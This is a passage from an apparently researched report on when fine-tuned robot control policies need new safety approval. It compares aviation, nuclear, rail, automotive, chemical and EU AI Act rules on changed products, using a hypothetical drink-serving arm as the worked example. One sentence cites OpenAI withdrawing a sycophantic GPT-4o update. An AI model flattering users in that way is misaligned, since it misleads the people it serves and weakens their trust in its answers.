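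This information did not reach everyone who needed it. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on the modifications. One of these modifications significantly increased the system's ability to lower the nose. FAA flight-test staff knew that the system had changed, but Courthouse News reported that certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training told the Inspector General they had not known.

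The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, according to Reuters. The FAA first carried out its own detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, between the two crashes, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

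The procedure was part of the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the certification had followed the FAA's rule for changed aircraft, which requires a fresh assessment of changed and affected areas but exempts unaffected ones. The reviewers judged that the process handled separate changes well, but not their cumulative effects, interactions between systems or how pilots would respond. They recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew.

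MCAS shows why such interactions matter. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists the function's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the aircraft's trim as separate safety issues. A false reading from one sensor is more dangerous if the function that acts on it is powerful and can act repeatedly. An engineer who studied only the increase in power, and assumed that the other two features were acceptable because they had been before, would underestimate the risk.

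### Why a weight update has no obvious unaffected part

Fine-tuning complicates impact analysis in two opposite ways. The first is that very little seems to have changed when the network is viewed from outside. If a developer trains a LoRA adapter and merges it into the original weights, the matrices stay the same size, and the robot performs the same number of multiplications in the same order. Analyses of memory, timing and control flow would therefore find almost no change. Data flow analysis would show that the motors may receive different commands, but not in which situations.

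Fine-tuning affects almost everything inside the network. Developers generally cannot point to the weights that implement one requirement, such as "pause if the person coughs", because the same weights contribute to many behaviours. In ordinary software, such a requirement corresponds to particular lines of code, and an engineer can often show that an edit elsewhere does not affect them.

With LoRA, a layer computes W₀x + BAx, so its output stays the same only for inputs x where BAx = 0. If x contains 4,096 numbers and the adapter has rank 8, those inputs form a subspace of at least 4,088 dimensions, but an input that comes from a real camera image will almost always have some component outside it, which changes the output. The change may be too small to matter or large enough to make the arm move when it should wait, and an engineer usually has to run the model to find out.

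Freezing part of the network only helps a little. A frozen layer that comes after an adapted one receives different inputs, so it is affected even though it hasn't changed, much like the altitude display. Layers before the first adapted one still give the same output for the same image. However, a tuned robot moves differently, so its camera captures different images, and some of these may be unlike anything in the approval tests.

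Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a model, and that current practice therefore requires a full assessment and a new safety case after each retraining.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes fine-tuning and learning during use among the changes that can invalidate a safety claim without any obvious failure. It proposes targeted regression tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation of the system for changes to core behaviour. This is sensible for a conventional machine, but with a fine-tuned control policy, the manufacturer may need the full evaluation to find out whether the core behaviour has changed.

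### Proposed repairs

Engineers cannot easily trace a change's effects inside the network, so researchers have tried to make them easier to trace outside it. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, tag the parts of a safety argument and turn each piece of evidence into a measurement or a logical formula. An engineer can then query the argument like a database to find which evidence a change has invalidated. The team demonstrated a research prototype on a camera-based emergency braking system for a factory vehicle.

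For the drink-serving arm, one piece of evidence might be the formula "stopping distance is less than distance to the face", with tags for speed and distance. An engineer could enter the tuned values and see at once whether the formula still held. The effects of changing the weights are harder to trace. A query will miss the cough response if nobody has tagged it as dependent on the weights, but tagging every behaviour that depends on them means the query will return nearly every behaviour after each round of tuning.

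*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) describes a partly automated method for analysing changes in the range of inputs that a model must handle. The method works out how such a change affects the datasets and performance requirements, and recommends how safety engineers should respond. The researchers demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving. It could help if an owner moved a robot from a bright kitchen to a dim bedroom. It suits preference tuning less well, because the inputs may stay much the same while the robot's response to them changes.

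Picardi and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem of retraining. In their approach, called transfer assurance, developers first build the safety case and add monitors for its assumptions. If a speech recogniser was trained only on adult voices, for instance, a monitor should detect when a child speaks. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess the effect on the safety case. The developers then retrain only part of the model, if possible, and repeat only the corresponding assurance work.

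This would save much effort, but it is still only a concept. Picardi and colleagues ran no experiment and acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for assuring part of a model that learns in increments. They consider only batch retraining away from the robot, not continuous learning during use. Some of the old evidence could clearly remain valid, such as checks that people had labelled the original training images correctly. It is much less clear that freezing some layers could keep behavioural test results valid, for the reasons given above.

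Later work has made the tracing more rigorous but has not closed this gap. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) notes that the procedure of Carlan and colleagues is tied to one template for machine-learning components, and offers a formal method that works with many templates. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes how tools can regenerate evidence for low-impact claims after an update, while people review the important ones. Some of that evidence comes from programs that check a mathematical model of the system. Such a model may exist for a robot arm's braking rule, but rarely exists for a large learned policy. The fuller method that Paterson, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues published in 2025 is also mainly for fixed models.

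Another approach is to write a broader claim from the start. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example in which the top claim of a fictional robot company's safety case covers both the current system and its updates over three months. An update would not automatically fall outside this claim, but the company would have to show in advance that the updates will be safe, which is at least as hard as analysing an existing one.

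### The drink-serving arm, claim by claim

In the hypothetical case from the first section, tuning raised the arm's speed near the person from 0.25 to 0.40 metres per second and cut its distance from the face from 0.30 to 0.15 metres. An engineer could begin by listing the claims in the safety case and marking what each depends on. The list below assumes that the face detector is a separate model, not trained on the owner's choices, and that the stop button is wired directly to the motor power.

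| Claim | Depends on speed or distance? | Depends on the tuned weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm can stop before it touches the face | Yes | Yes |
| An accidental touch would be too gentle to injure | Yes | Yes |
| The person has time to turn away | Yes | Yes |
| The face detector works at the closest approach | Yes | No |
| The arm keeps the cup level | Yes | Yes |
| The arm recognises a cough as a reason to pause | No | Yes |
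| The arm lets go only when the person is holding the cup | No | Yes |
| The stop button cuts power to the motors | No | No |
| The parts that touch the drink are food-safe | No | No |

Some of these claims need careful checking. The stop button still cuts the power, but whether this stops the arm in time depends on the arm's speed. The face detector's weights are unchanged, but a face 0.15 metres away fills more of the picture than the faces in the approval tests did, so the old results may not apply.

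The first claim also shows why the engineer must analyse the changes together. Suppose the arm takes 0.2 seconds to react to a fault and then slows by 1 metre per second every second (again, illustrative figures). It travels at full speed while it reacts and then brakes, so:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

| Speed (m/s) | Distance from the face (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Room to spare (m) |
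|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

Either the higher speed or the shorter distance alone leaves enough room, but with both, the arm touches the face. An engineer who compared each change separately with the approved baseline would have accepted both.

The owner's choices changed the arm's speed and distance by changing the policy's weights, so the cough and cup-release claims need checking too, although nobody gave feedback about either. If speed and distance were ordinary settings, the engineer would only need to check the claims marked "yes" in the first column. A limit outside the policy could restore the approved speed and distance, which would make the stopping claim valid again. It would not show that the arm still pauses for a cough, because the tuned weights would still be in use.

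## Which changes need a new approval in safety-critical industries?

Once engineers know what a change affects, someone has to decide whether the existing approval still covers the product. Most safety-critical industries have written conditions, called re-verification triggers, under which a changed product needs new tests or a new approval. Industries differ in the conditions they use and in who applies them. The FAA makes the final decision on how to classify a change to an aircraft, whereas the operator of a nuclear plant usually decides for itself and keeps a record for the regulator.

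### Minor, major, significant and substantial

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Two parts of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes to Type Certificates* and *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, set out the rules for changing the design afterwards.

| Class of change | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor (14 CFR 21.93) | No appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness | The applicant can use a method acceptable to the FAA before sending it any data |
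| Major (21.93) | Any other change | The applicant must supply data and show that the change and the areas it affects meet the safety standards |
| Significant (21.101) | A major change that meets one of the automatic criteria below | The change and the areas it affects must meet the latest standards, with some exceptions |
| Substantial (21.19) | So extensive that it needs "a substantially complete investigation of compliance" | The applicant needs a new type certificate |

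Every major change to an aircraft needs approval, whether or not it is classed as "significant". That label determines which edition of the standards applies. If a change is not significant, the applicant can usually keep to the older standards under which the FAA approved the aircraft. Meeting the latest standards may require redesigning parts that the applicant did not plan to change, so the label can greatly affect the cost.

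A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the change invalidates the assumptions used for certification. The FAA's guidance *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) applies these criteria to the aircraft as a whole. Converting a land-based aeroplane to operate from water or flying it outside its approved design limits invalidates the certification assumptions.

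Fine-tuning a robot doesn't change its shape or materials, so of these criteria only the one about assumptions could apply. Whether it does depends on how people interpret "assumptions", which aviation specialists have disputed for the past two years.

### Earlier changes count too

A manufacturer could avoid the "significant" label by splitting a large change into small ones. To prevent this, section 21.101 requires the FAA to consider each change together with all relevant earlier ones. In the FAA's example, an applicant proposes to increase an aircraft's weight by 5%, after earlier increases of 4% and 3%. The FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12%. It counts the increases made since the applicant last brought the standards for the affected area up to date.

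The FAA also expects applicants to disclose a planned series of changes at the start, and it can reassess the whole group if it finds that a new application belongs to a series. When the FAA introduced the present rules in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), it cited as its reason a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes.

Undoing a change can also need approval. If the applicant did not plan from the start for removing an aircraft modification, with instructions and standards for the restored aircraft, the removal may itself count as a significant change. A robot manufacturer that offers a "reset to factory behaviour" button would do well to test the reset robot, because the owner may have changed the gripper or moved house in the meantime.

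### What the FAA's committee proposed

Congress passed a law on aircraft certification after the 737 MAX crashes, and in 2024 the FAA set up a committee to advise on the rules for changed aircraft. The committee's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) made 14 recommendations. A working group of aviation authorities from several countries criticised some of them, and the FAA asked for more detail. The committee responded in July 2026 with *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026). The FAA would have to amend its regulations and guidance to put the proposals into effect.

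The most useful proposal for learning systems is a method for finding the affected area. The applicant breaks the aircraft down into components, functions and characteristics, and puts each one into a category:

| Category | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Directly affected | The applicant is deliberately changing it | Needs a new demonstration that it meets the standards |
| 2. Indirectly affected | It stays the same, but the conditions around it change | Needs a new demonstration |
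| 3. Undetermined | Nobody knows yet whether its conditions change | Needs investigation |
| 4. Unaffected | Its conditions stay the same | The original demonstration remains valid |

The applicant must move everything out of category 3 before the certification plan is final. An item can move to category 4 only if an investigation shows that its conditions are the same as before and the FAA agrees. If the applicant skips the investigation, or the result is inconclusive, the item goes into category 2.

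Suppose a manufacturer fits a new wing to an existing airliner. The wing is in category 1. The part of the fuselage that holds it is in category 2 because it now carries different loads. The fuselage further forward and aft starts in category 3. Engineers could attach strain gauges there and fly the aircraft. If the readings match those from the original aircraft, that part is unaffected. If they differ, the engineers treat that part as affected too and measure further along until the readings match.

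The committee also said that applicants can cite old test results instead of testing again if the results have enough margin to cover the new conditions. The part still counts as affected, so the applicant has to explain openly why the old results are enough. For the tuned drink-serving arm, which moves at 0.40 metres per second, old contact tests at 0.50 metres per second might still support the claim that a touch would not injure anyone. The claim would stay on the list for review, and somebody would have to check that the tests also covered the arm's new path.

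Some safety requirements apply to the whole aircraft, and these widen the affected area further. A new cockpit display may physically affect only its bracket and wiring, but the applicant must also consider how a false reading on it could combine with other failures. The landing gear would stay outside the affected area because it plays no part in those failures. If new software adds one alert, the applicant must review the whole cockpit, in case the alert distracts or overloads the crew in an emergency.

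In its 2024 report, the committee tried to limit this growth by considering practicality when drawing the boundary of the affected area. The authorities objected, and the committee accepted that applicants should identify the whole affected area first and request exceptions afterwards. Otherwise, an applicant could leave out an expensive item without having to justify it.

For the reasons given in the previous section, the method would put almost every behaviour of a fine-tuned control policy into category 2. The committee recognises a similar difficulty in complex systems, where proving that nothing has changed can take as much work as demonstrating compliance again, and there too the item counts as affected. This is the right default for safety, but under it the manufacturer of a robot that learns every week would have to repeat nearly every test each week.

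### Why the definitions were disputed

The definitions partly determine how many changes count as significant. In 2024 the committee proposed defining a "product level change" as one that affects an aircraft's "key operational and design characteristics" enough to make the aircraft distinct from its predecessor. The authorities wanted "or" instead of "and", because the definition could otherwise exclude a change that affected only operational or only design characteristics. They also found the definition complex and imprecise, and warned that it might reduce the number of changes classed as significant. The committee replied that it had never meant to require both, and replaced the phrase with a single list of key characteristics, which includes system architecture, operating limits, handling and crew size.

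The disagreement over "assumptions used for certification" was harder to resolve. The 2024 definition treated the assumptions as invalid if a change brought new types of hazard, or if the applicant could not reuse or extrapolate the original way of showing compliance. The authorities objected that allowing extrapolation would let applicants avoid having changes classified as significant. The committee thought the authorities had confused extending a test method with extending test data, but it removed the reference to extrapolation anyway. The committee also complained that people saw the existing definition as a "wild card" for classifying changes as significant.

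Under the 2026 definition, the assumptions fail when a change creates or alters hazards so much that the applicant cannot reuse the original approach, for instance because the aircraft needs new test methods. In the committee's helicopter examples, installing a cargo hoist is not significant, but the first approval to carry people on a hoist is. Reducing the number of pilots for instrument flying from two to one is also significant. Updates to avionics or flight-deck software are generally not significant if they leave the crew's controls and displays unaffected and need no new verification methods. The committee's reason is that such updates seldom create new hazards for the whole aircraft.

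This definition would be a poor trigger for a personalised robot. The tuned drink-serving arm is tested the same way as the original, by running hand-overs and measuring speed, distance and force. Because that method still works, the assumptions could count as valid even if the arm now touched the person's face. This is tolerable in aviation because the applicant would still have to show that a major change was safe. A robot manufacturer would lose that protection if it borrowed only the test for significant changes and let all lesser changes through without review.

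The two sides also disagreed about whether a newer safety standard can make a change significant. The authorities argued that if a newer standard covers a hazard that the old one missed, and the change affects that area, the original assumptions may no longer be valid. One of their examples was a new wing on an aircraft approved before the current rules on fuel tank safety. The committee disagreed, arguing that no past change had been classed as significant for this reason alone, that authorities would apply such a test inconsistently, and that the cost could discourage safety improvements to older aircraft. It recommended instead that applicants not be allowed to use an older standard wherever that standard is inadequate, however the change is classed.

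### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

A US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and analyses the accidents it must withstand. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator can alter the plant without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change passes two tests. It must not require an amendment to the technical specifications in the licence, and the answer to all of the following questions must be no. Would the change:

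1. increase the frequency of an accident in the report more than minimally?
2. increase the likelihood of a malfunction in safety-important equipment more than minimally?
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse?
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover?
6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover?
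7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material?
8. depart from a method of evaluation used in the safety analysis?

If any answer is yes, the operator needs a licence amendment before making the change. Otherwise, the operator may make the change but must keep a written evaluation explaining why no amendment was needed. It must also send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months.

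The tuned drink-serving arm would easily fail this test because it moves much faster near the person, which would make a collision more than minimally worse. The question about unanalysed types of accident is harder to answer because somebody first has to imagine one, such as the arm letting go of a hot drink when the person coughs. The question about methods would also be useful in robotics, since it would reveal when a manufacturer had switched to a more lenient simulator and then reported that tuning had done no harm.

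The phrase "more than minimal" replaced a stricter approach. NRC (1999) describes a staff proposal to drop the older test, which depended on whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question", and to allow minimal increases. The staff suggested treating an increase in the consequences of an accident as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory guideline, with a lower cap for particular accidents. A 1999 advisory letter, published by the NRC, responds that the 10% figure lacked sufficient justification, even though staff and industry agreed on it, and raises the question of how to manage incremental changes.

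A calculation shows why increments matter here. Suppose that the calculated radiation dose from an accident is 5 units and the guideline is 25. The gap is 20, so the first change may add 2 units. The safety analysis report then includes the result, as section 50.59 provides, and the next change may add 10% of the remaining 18. After n such changes, the dose is:

25 − 20 × 0.9ⁿ

After seven changes the dose is about 15.4 units, three times the original 5, although each increase was "minimal". The dose never reaches 25, and the lower cap could stop the series sooner. But if the operator had to compare every change with the original dose, the second change would exceed the limit. The choice of baseline can therefore matter as much as the threshold.

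Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators answer some of the questions using estimates of how often the core would suffer damage or the plant would have a large early release of radiation. Operators would consider these estimates together with safety margins and backup protections. They could also make some changes to their analytical methods without prior approval if the NRC had approved their process for checking models. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

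This could make the decisions more consistent, but it requires a detailed model of how the plant can fail, which nuclear engineers have spent decades developing. Few manufacturers of home robots could estimate how often an arm will hit someone, let alone how much a month of tuning has changed that rate.

### Rail, road vehicles and chemical plants

Under EU Regulation 402/2013, a railway company that wants to make a technical, operational or organisational change first decides whether it affects safety at all. If it does, the company uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant, based on six criteria:

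- **Failure consequence:** the worst credible result if the changed system fails, given the safety barriers outside it.
- **Novelty:** how new the change is to the railway industry and to the company itself.
- **Complexity:** how complicated the change is.
- **Monitoring:** whether the company would be unable to monitor the change in service and intervene.
- **Reversibility:** whether it would be unable to go back to the earlier system.
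- **Additionality:** how the change adds to recent safety-related changes that the company did not judge significant.

For a significant change, the company must carry out a formal risk assessment, and an independent body must examine that assessment. Otherwise, the company only has to document why it decided the change was not significant. The regulation sets no scores or weights for this decision, so two companies could classify the same change differently.

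The monitoring and reversibility criteria are unusual because they concern how well a company could recover from a misjudgement. Robots that report near misses do better on monitoring, and adapters do better on reversibility than full fine-tuning because they are easy to remove. OpenAI needed both monitoring and reversibility to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update. However, reversibility helps less where the first failure could injure someone, so it shouldn't outweigh the consequences of failure.

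UN Regulation 156 requires road vehicle manufacturers to have a process for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether the update affects any system that needed approval, adds or enables functions that were absent at approval, or affects safe driving in any other way. If the approval no longer covers the updated vehicle, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval.

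The regulation also provides for an identifier, the RXSWIN, for the software that matters for approval under a particular UN regulation, such as the one on steering. The X stands for that regulation's number. When a software change leads to an extended or new approval, the manufacturer must change the identifier. An inspector can read it through the vehicle's diagnostic port and compare it with the approval records. Manufacturers must also record the software versions before and after each update, with data for checking that nobody has altered them.

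A robot could have a similar record of its weights. Software can compute a hash, a short code that will almost certainly differ if even one weight changes, and compare it with the hash of the approved version. This would show whether the robot was still in its approved configuration, but not whether a change was dangerous. UN Regulation 156 works well for updates that a manufacturer prepares once and sends to thousands of similar cars. If thousands of owners tuned their own robots, each robot would have a different hash and none would be in the approved configuration.

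Chemical plants use a procedure called management of change. In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's standard for highly hazardous chemicals requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effects on safety and health, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The rule applies to temporary changes too. At Flixborough in England, nobody had properly analysed the design of a temporary pipe that bypassed a damaged reactor. The pipe failed in 1974, and the explosion killed 28 people.

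The US standard exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. For example, a worker can swap a worn valve for another of the same specification without a review. The exemption keeps reviews from overwhelming the plant, and it works because a valve's material, size and pressure rating describe most of what matters about it.

Passing the original acceptance tests is not enough to exempt a tuned policy as a replacement in kind, although a robot manufacturer might want to treat it as one. As with the simulated feeding robot in the first section, a policy can score well on tests and still have a serious fault. A specification for a learned policy also leaves out far more behaviour than a specification for a valve.

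### Four kinds of trigger

Safety-critical industries word their tests for new approval differently, but most of the conditions concern a changed assumption, a higher risk, a changed purpose or accumulated changes. Software could partly check for each of these on a fine-tuned robot.

| Trigger | Example in existing rules | What software could check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed assumption | Certification assumptions in aviation | Whether speed, load or lighting is outside the range in the safety case | Assumptions that nobody wrote down or that no sensor can measure |
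| Raised risk | "More than minimal" increases at nuclear plants | Stopping distance, contact force and results on a fixed set of tests | New kinds of accident, and how much extra risk is acceptable |
| Changed purpose | First approval to carry people on a helicopter hoist | Whether a requested task is on the approved list | Whether a familiar task has become a different use |
| Accumulated change | Successive weight increases in aviation | The total difference from the approved baseline in each measured quantity | Which changes interact, and which unmeasured behaviours have drifted |

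The check for accumulated change is the easiest to automate. Suppose the drink-serving arm trains once a week and gets 12.5% faster each time. Its speed rises from the approved 0.25 metres per second to 0.28, 0.32, 0.36 and 0.40. Software that allows increases of up to 15% will accept all four updates if it compares each version with the previous week's. If it compares each with the approved version instead, it will stop the second, which is about 27% faster. The manufacturer only has to store the approved figures and prevent updates from overwriting them.

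Assumptions are easy to check if engineers have expressed them as numbers. A robot can detect that its kitchen is darker than any in the approval tests, but it is much less likely to detect that its owner has stopped watching it. Aviation regulators would look closely at a proposal to remove one of two pilots, but an owner who starts reading during meals similarly reduces human supervision without telling anybody.

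The owner's request partly reveals a change of purpose. For example, an arm approved to serve drinks could refuse to train on demonstrations of shaving. But if a visiting grandchild sits in the owner's chair, the requested task is still "hand over a drink", even though the child's face is lower and the child may grab the cup. A manufacturer could add a height check, but someone would first have to anticipate the problem.

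Raised risk is the hardest to check automatically. A formula can show that the arm needs more room to stop, because engineers already understand that hazard. But to show with 95% confidence that the arm fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 hand-overs, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 hand-overs without a failure. It could run them in simulation, but in the ManiGuard experiments, violation rates in simulation barely correlated with those on a real arm. An automatic check can therefore show that a tuned robot exceeds a known limit with much more confidence than it can show that the robot is safe.

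### The incentive to call a change small

The main criticism of these systems is that companies classify their own changes and usually benefit from a lower class. In aviation, a lower class can mean that the change only has to meet older standards. At a nuclear plant it avoids an application to the regulator, and on a European railway it avoids the formal risk assessment. Terms such as "appreciable", "minimal" and "significant" leave room for interpretation, so even honest engineers may settle on the convenient interpretation when they are under pressure to meet a deadline.

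The same interest can influence the rules. All 23 voting members of the FAA's Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee represented manufacturers, other aviation companies or trade associations, while the aviation authorities took part as observers. Of the 22 members who returned ballots on the 2026 proposals, 16 agreed with them as written, six agreed with comments or exceptions, and none opposed them. Agreement among these members is weak evidence that the definitions are strict enough. But their companies know better than anyone where the current wording fails, and the committee adopted several of the authorities' corrections.

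Regulators check how companies classify their changes. An aircraft manufacturer proposes a class for a change, and FAA staff make the final decision with the help of published tables of examples. Nuclear operators must explain in writing why a change needed no license amendment, so an inspector can challenge the reasoning later. But a regulator who relies on the applicant's description can approve the wrong thing, as happened with the 737 MAX, and a later inspection may come after an accident.

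The committee's argument about cost also deserves some weight. If owners had to bring all the affected areas of an old aircraft up to the latest standards every time they improved it, they might keep the old equipment. The same could happen with robots. An owner should be able to slow down a robot arm that moves too fast for comfort without waiting for a new approval, and a manufacturer that fears a full review may delay a safety fix. This is a reason to speed up approval for changes that plainly reduce risk, but not to let companies describe uncertain changes as small.

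A better way to counter the incentive is to make uncertainty count against the applicant. Under the committee's proposed rule for undetermined areas, a manufacturer must treat an area as affected unless it can show otherwise, so it gains nothing by failing to investigate. Comparing every change with a fixed baseline also removes the advantage of splitting a change into small steps.

Both rules would suit personal robots, but the existing systems also depend on someone noticing and classifying the change before it takes effect. An airline has engineers for this, and a nuclear plant has staff who know section 50.59 well, but the owner of a drink-serving arm just picks the quicker of two hand-overs. In practice, the manufacturer would have to classify the change in advance by writing software that controls which tuned versions may run, and it would have a commercial reason to set the limits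 loosely.

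## When does EU law treat a tuned AI system or robot as a new product?

Before selling a regulated product in the European Union, a company must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the product against legal requirements. If somebody later makes a "substantial modification", EU law treats the result as a new product that needs a new assessment. Several laws define the term, and a tuned robot could count as new under one definition but not under another.

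### Three definitions

The Blue Guide, the European Commission's general guide to product rules, contains the established test. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper that Daniel Schnurr wrote for a think tank on regulation, lists its three criteria. A changed product is new if:

- its performance, purpose or type differs from the original in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee
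- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased
- somebody makes the changed product available or, where applicable, puts it into service.

The Blue Guide is not binding, but two regulations have their own binding definitions. The AI Act's definition (point 23 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*) covers changes after sale or first use that the provider, the company responsible for the system, did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or modify the purpose for which the system was assessed. High-risk AI includes systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, and safety components of some regulated products. The requirements include risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

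The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, has a narrower definition in Article 3(16). It covers physical and digital changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The hazard or risk must also be serious enough to require a particular kind of remedy.

| | Blue Guide | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
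| Unforeseen change | To performance, purpose or type | To the AI system | To the machine, by physical or digital means |
| Effect | A different kind of hazard or a higher risk | Compliance affected, or a new purpose | A new hazard or a higher risk |
| Further condition | Somebody makes the product available or puts it into service | None | The machine needs new guards or protective devices that involve altering its safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength |

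After tuning, the drink-serving arm moved faster and stopped closer to the person's face, which clearly increased the risk. Under the Blue Guide, however, it is debatable whether an owner who keeps using the same arm at home has made it available or put it into service. The AI Act avoids this problem because Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current user keeps the system (springlex.netlify.app, 2024).

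The tuned arm might not meet the Machinery Regulation's extra condition. If its existing controller can cap the speed again, the arm may not need a new protective device. On a literal reading, the tuning would then not be a substantial modification, even though the arm can now hit somebody's face. The condition suits a factory that speeds up a press and has to fit a new guard connected to the controls, but not a change of weights, because the obvious remedy is often to restore the old weights.

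The word "affected" in the AI Act's definition is ambiguous. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, the part of the Act's preamble on this subject, refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Nearly every round of fine-tuning fits that description. If a change must actually affect compliance, somebody has to test the tuned system to find out whether the law requires a new assessment. A preamble can guide the interpretation of an article but can't override it, so the "may affect" reading is not certain to prevail.

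An owner who teaches the arm to move more slowly might also affect its compliance, because "affected" doesn't mean "worsened". The Blue Guide and the Machinery Regulation, by contrast, both require a new hazard or a higher risk.

When a modified product needs a new assessment, the Blue Guide allows the manufacturer to keep test results and documents for aspects that the modification does not affect, according to CERRE. It also allows manufacturers to treat software updates as maintenance if the updates do not affect compliance. Aviation takes much the same approach and has the same difficulty with neural networks.

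### Learning that the provider planned

Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". CERRE thinks the exception may cover learning from users' interactions and feedback, as long as the changes stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

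Whether the exception covers preference tuning depends largely on how precisely the provider must describe a change for it to count as determined in advance. A manufacturer could write that the arm will learn its owner's preferred way of receiving a drink, but that describes a method of learning without limiting the result. Since the exception refers to changes in "performance" as well as in the system, this description probably isn't enough. A better one would say that the arm may learn any hand-over at up to 0.25 metres per second that stops at least 0.30 metres from the face. The exception would then have stopped applying to the arm in the example as soon as tuning took it past either limit.

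Even those limits would not cover the arm's response to a cough or its other behaviour. To rely on the exception with confidence, the manufacturer would need to state which safety behaviours tuning must preserve and have evidence that tuning preserves them.

The exception also concerns systems that adapt automatically. If a care home's technician copied the weights to another computer, fine-tuned them on the home's own recordings and loaded them back, it would be harder to call this the planned learning of the original system. The change could still fall outside the definition of a substantial modification if the provider had foreseen it in the conformity assessment. Otherwise, it would be substantial if it affected the system's compliance or changed its purpose.

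Providers can therefore influence later classifications through how they first describe the system. CERRE calls this a "strategic choice", because a broader initial assessment costs the provider more but leaves less for others to reassess. Providers have an incentive to write a broad description and test only part of what it covers. An independent assessor could challenge that, but many manufacturers assess their own products.

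### What changed in 2026

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The amendment also changed the treatment of robots by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of EU product laws, so that manufacturers would not have to follow two overlapping sets of rules. For products in Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, together with the product law. For those in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the product law has to incorporate the rest.

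As a result, the AI Act's duty to reassess a modified system and its exception for planned learning no longer apply directly to machinery. The narrower definition in the Machinery Regulation applies instead. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 43, which contains the exception, is not among the provisions they must reflect, so the Commission does not have to copy it. The Machinery Regulation also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned, so a manufacturer could still argue that this covers what its robot learned.

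Medical devices stay in Section A, so the definition that applies to the drink-serving arm's tuning can depend on whether the arm is a medical device or ordinary machinery. If a company sold two mechanically identical arms, one intended to treat or compensate for a disability and the other for convenience, the same month of tuning might trigger a new assessment for only one of them. The medical arm would first have to qualify as high-risk, and under the product route it can do so only if it needs an independent assessment.

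The amendment also clarified that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, user assistance or performance. A model that learns which cup the owner likes would fall outside the definition. If the same model also controls how a robot's arm approaches a person's face, the manufacturer could hardly rely on the exclusion.

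The Act's high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly after the relevant date, with separate rules for systems intended for public authorities. According to the preamble published in the Official Journal of the European Union, once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. The text does not specify whether an owner's tuning changes the "design" of one unit. If tuning doesn't count as a design change, thousands of robots could learn different behaviour while their model keeps its exemption.

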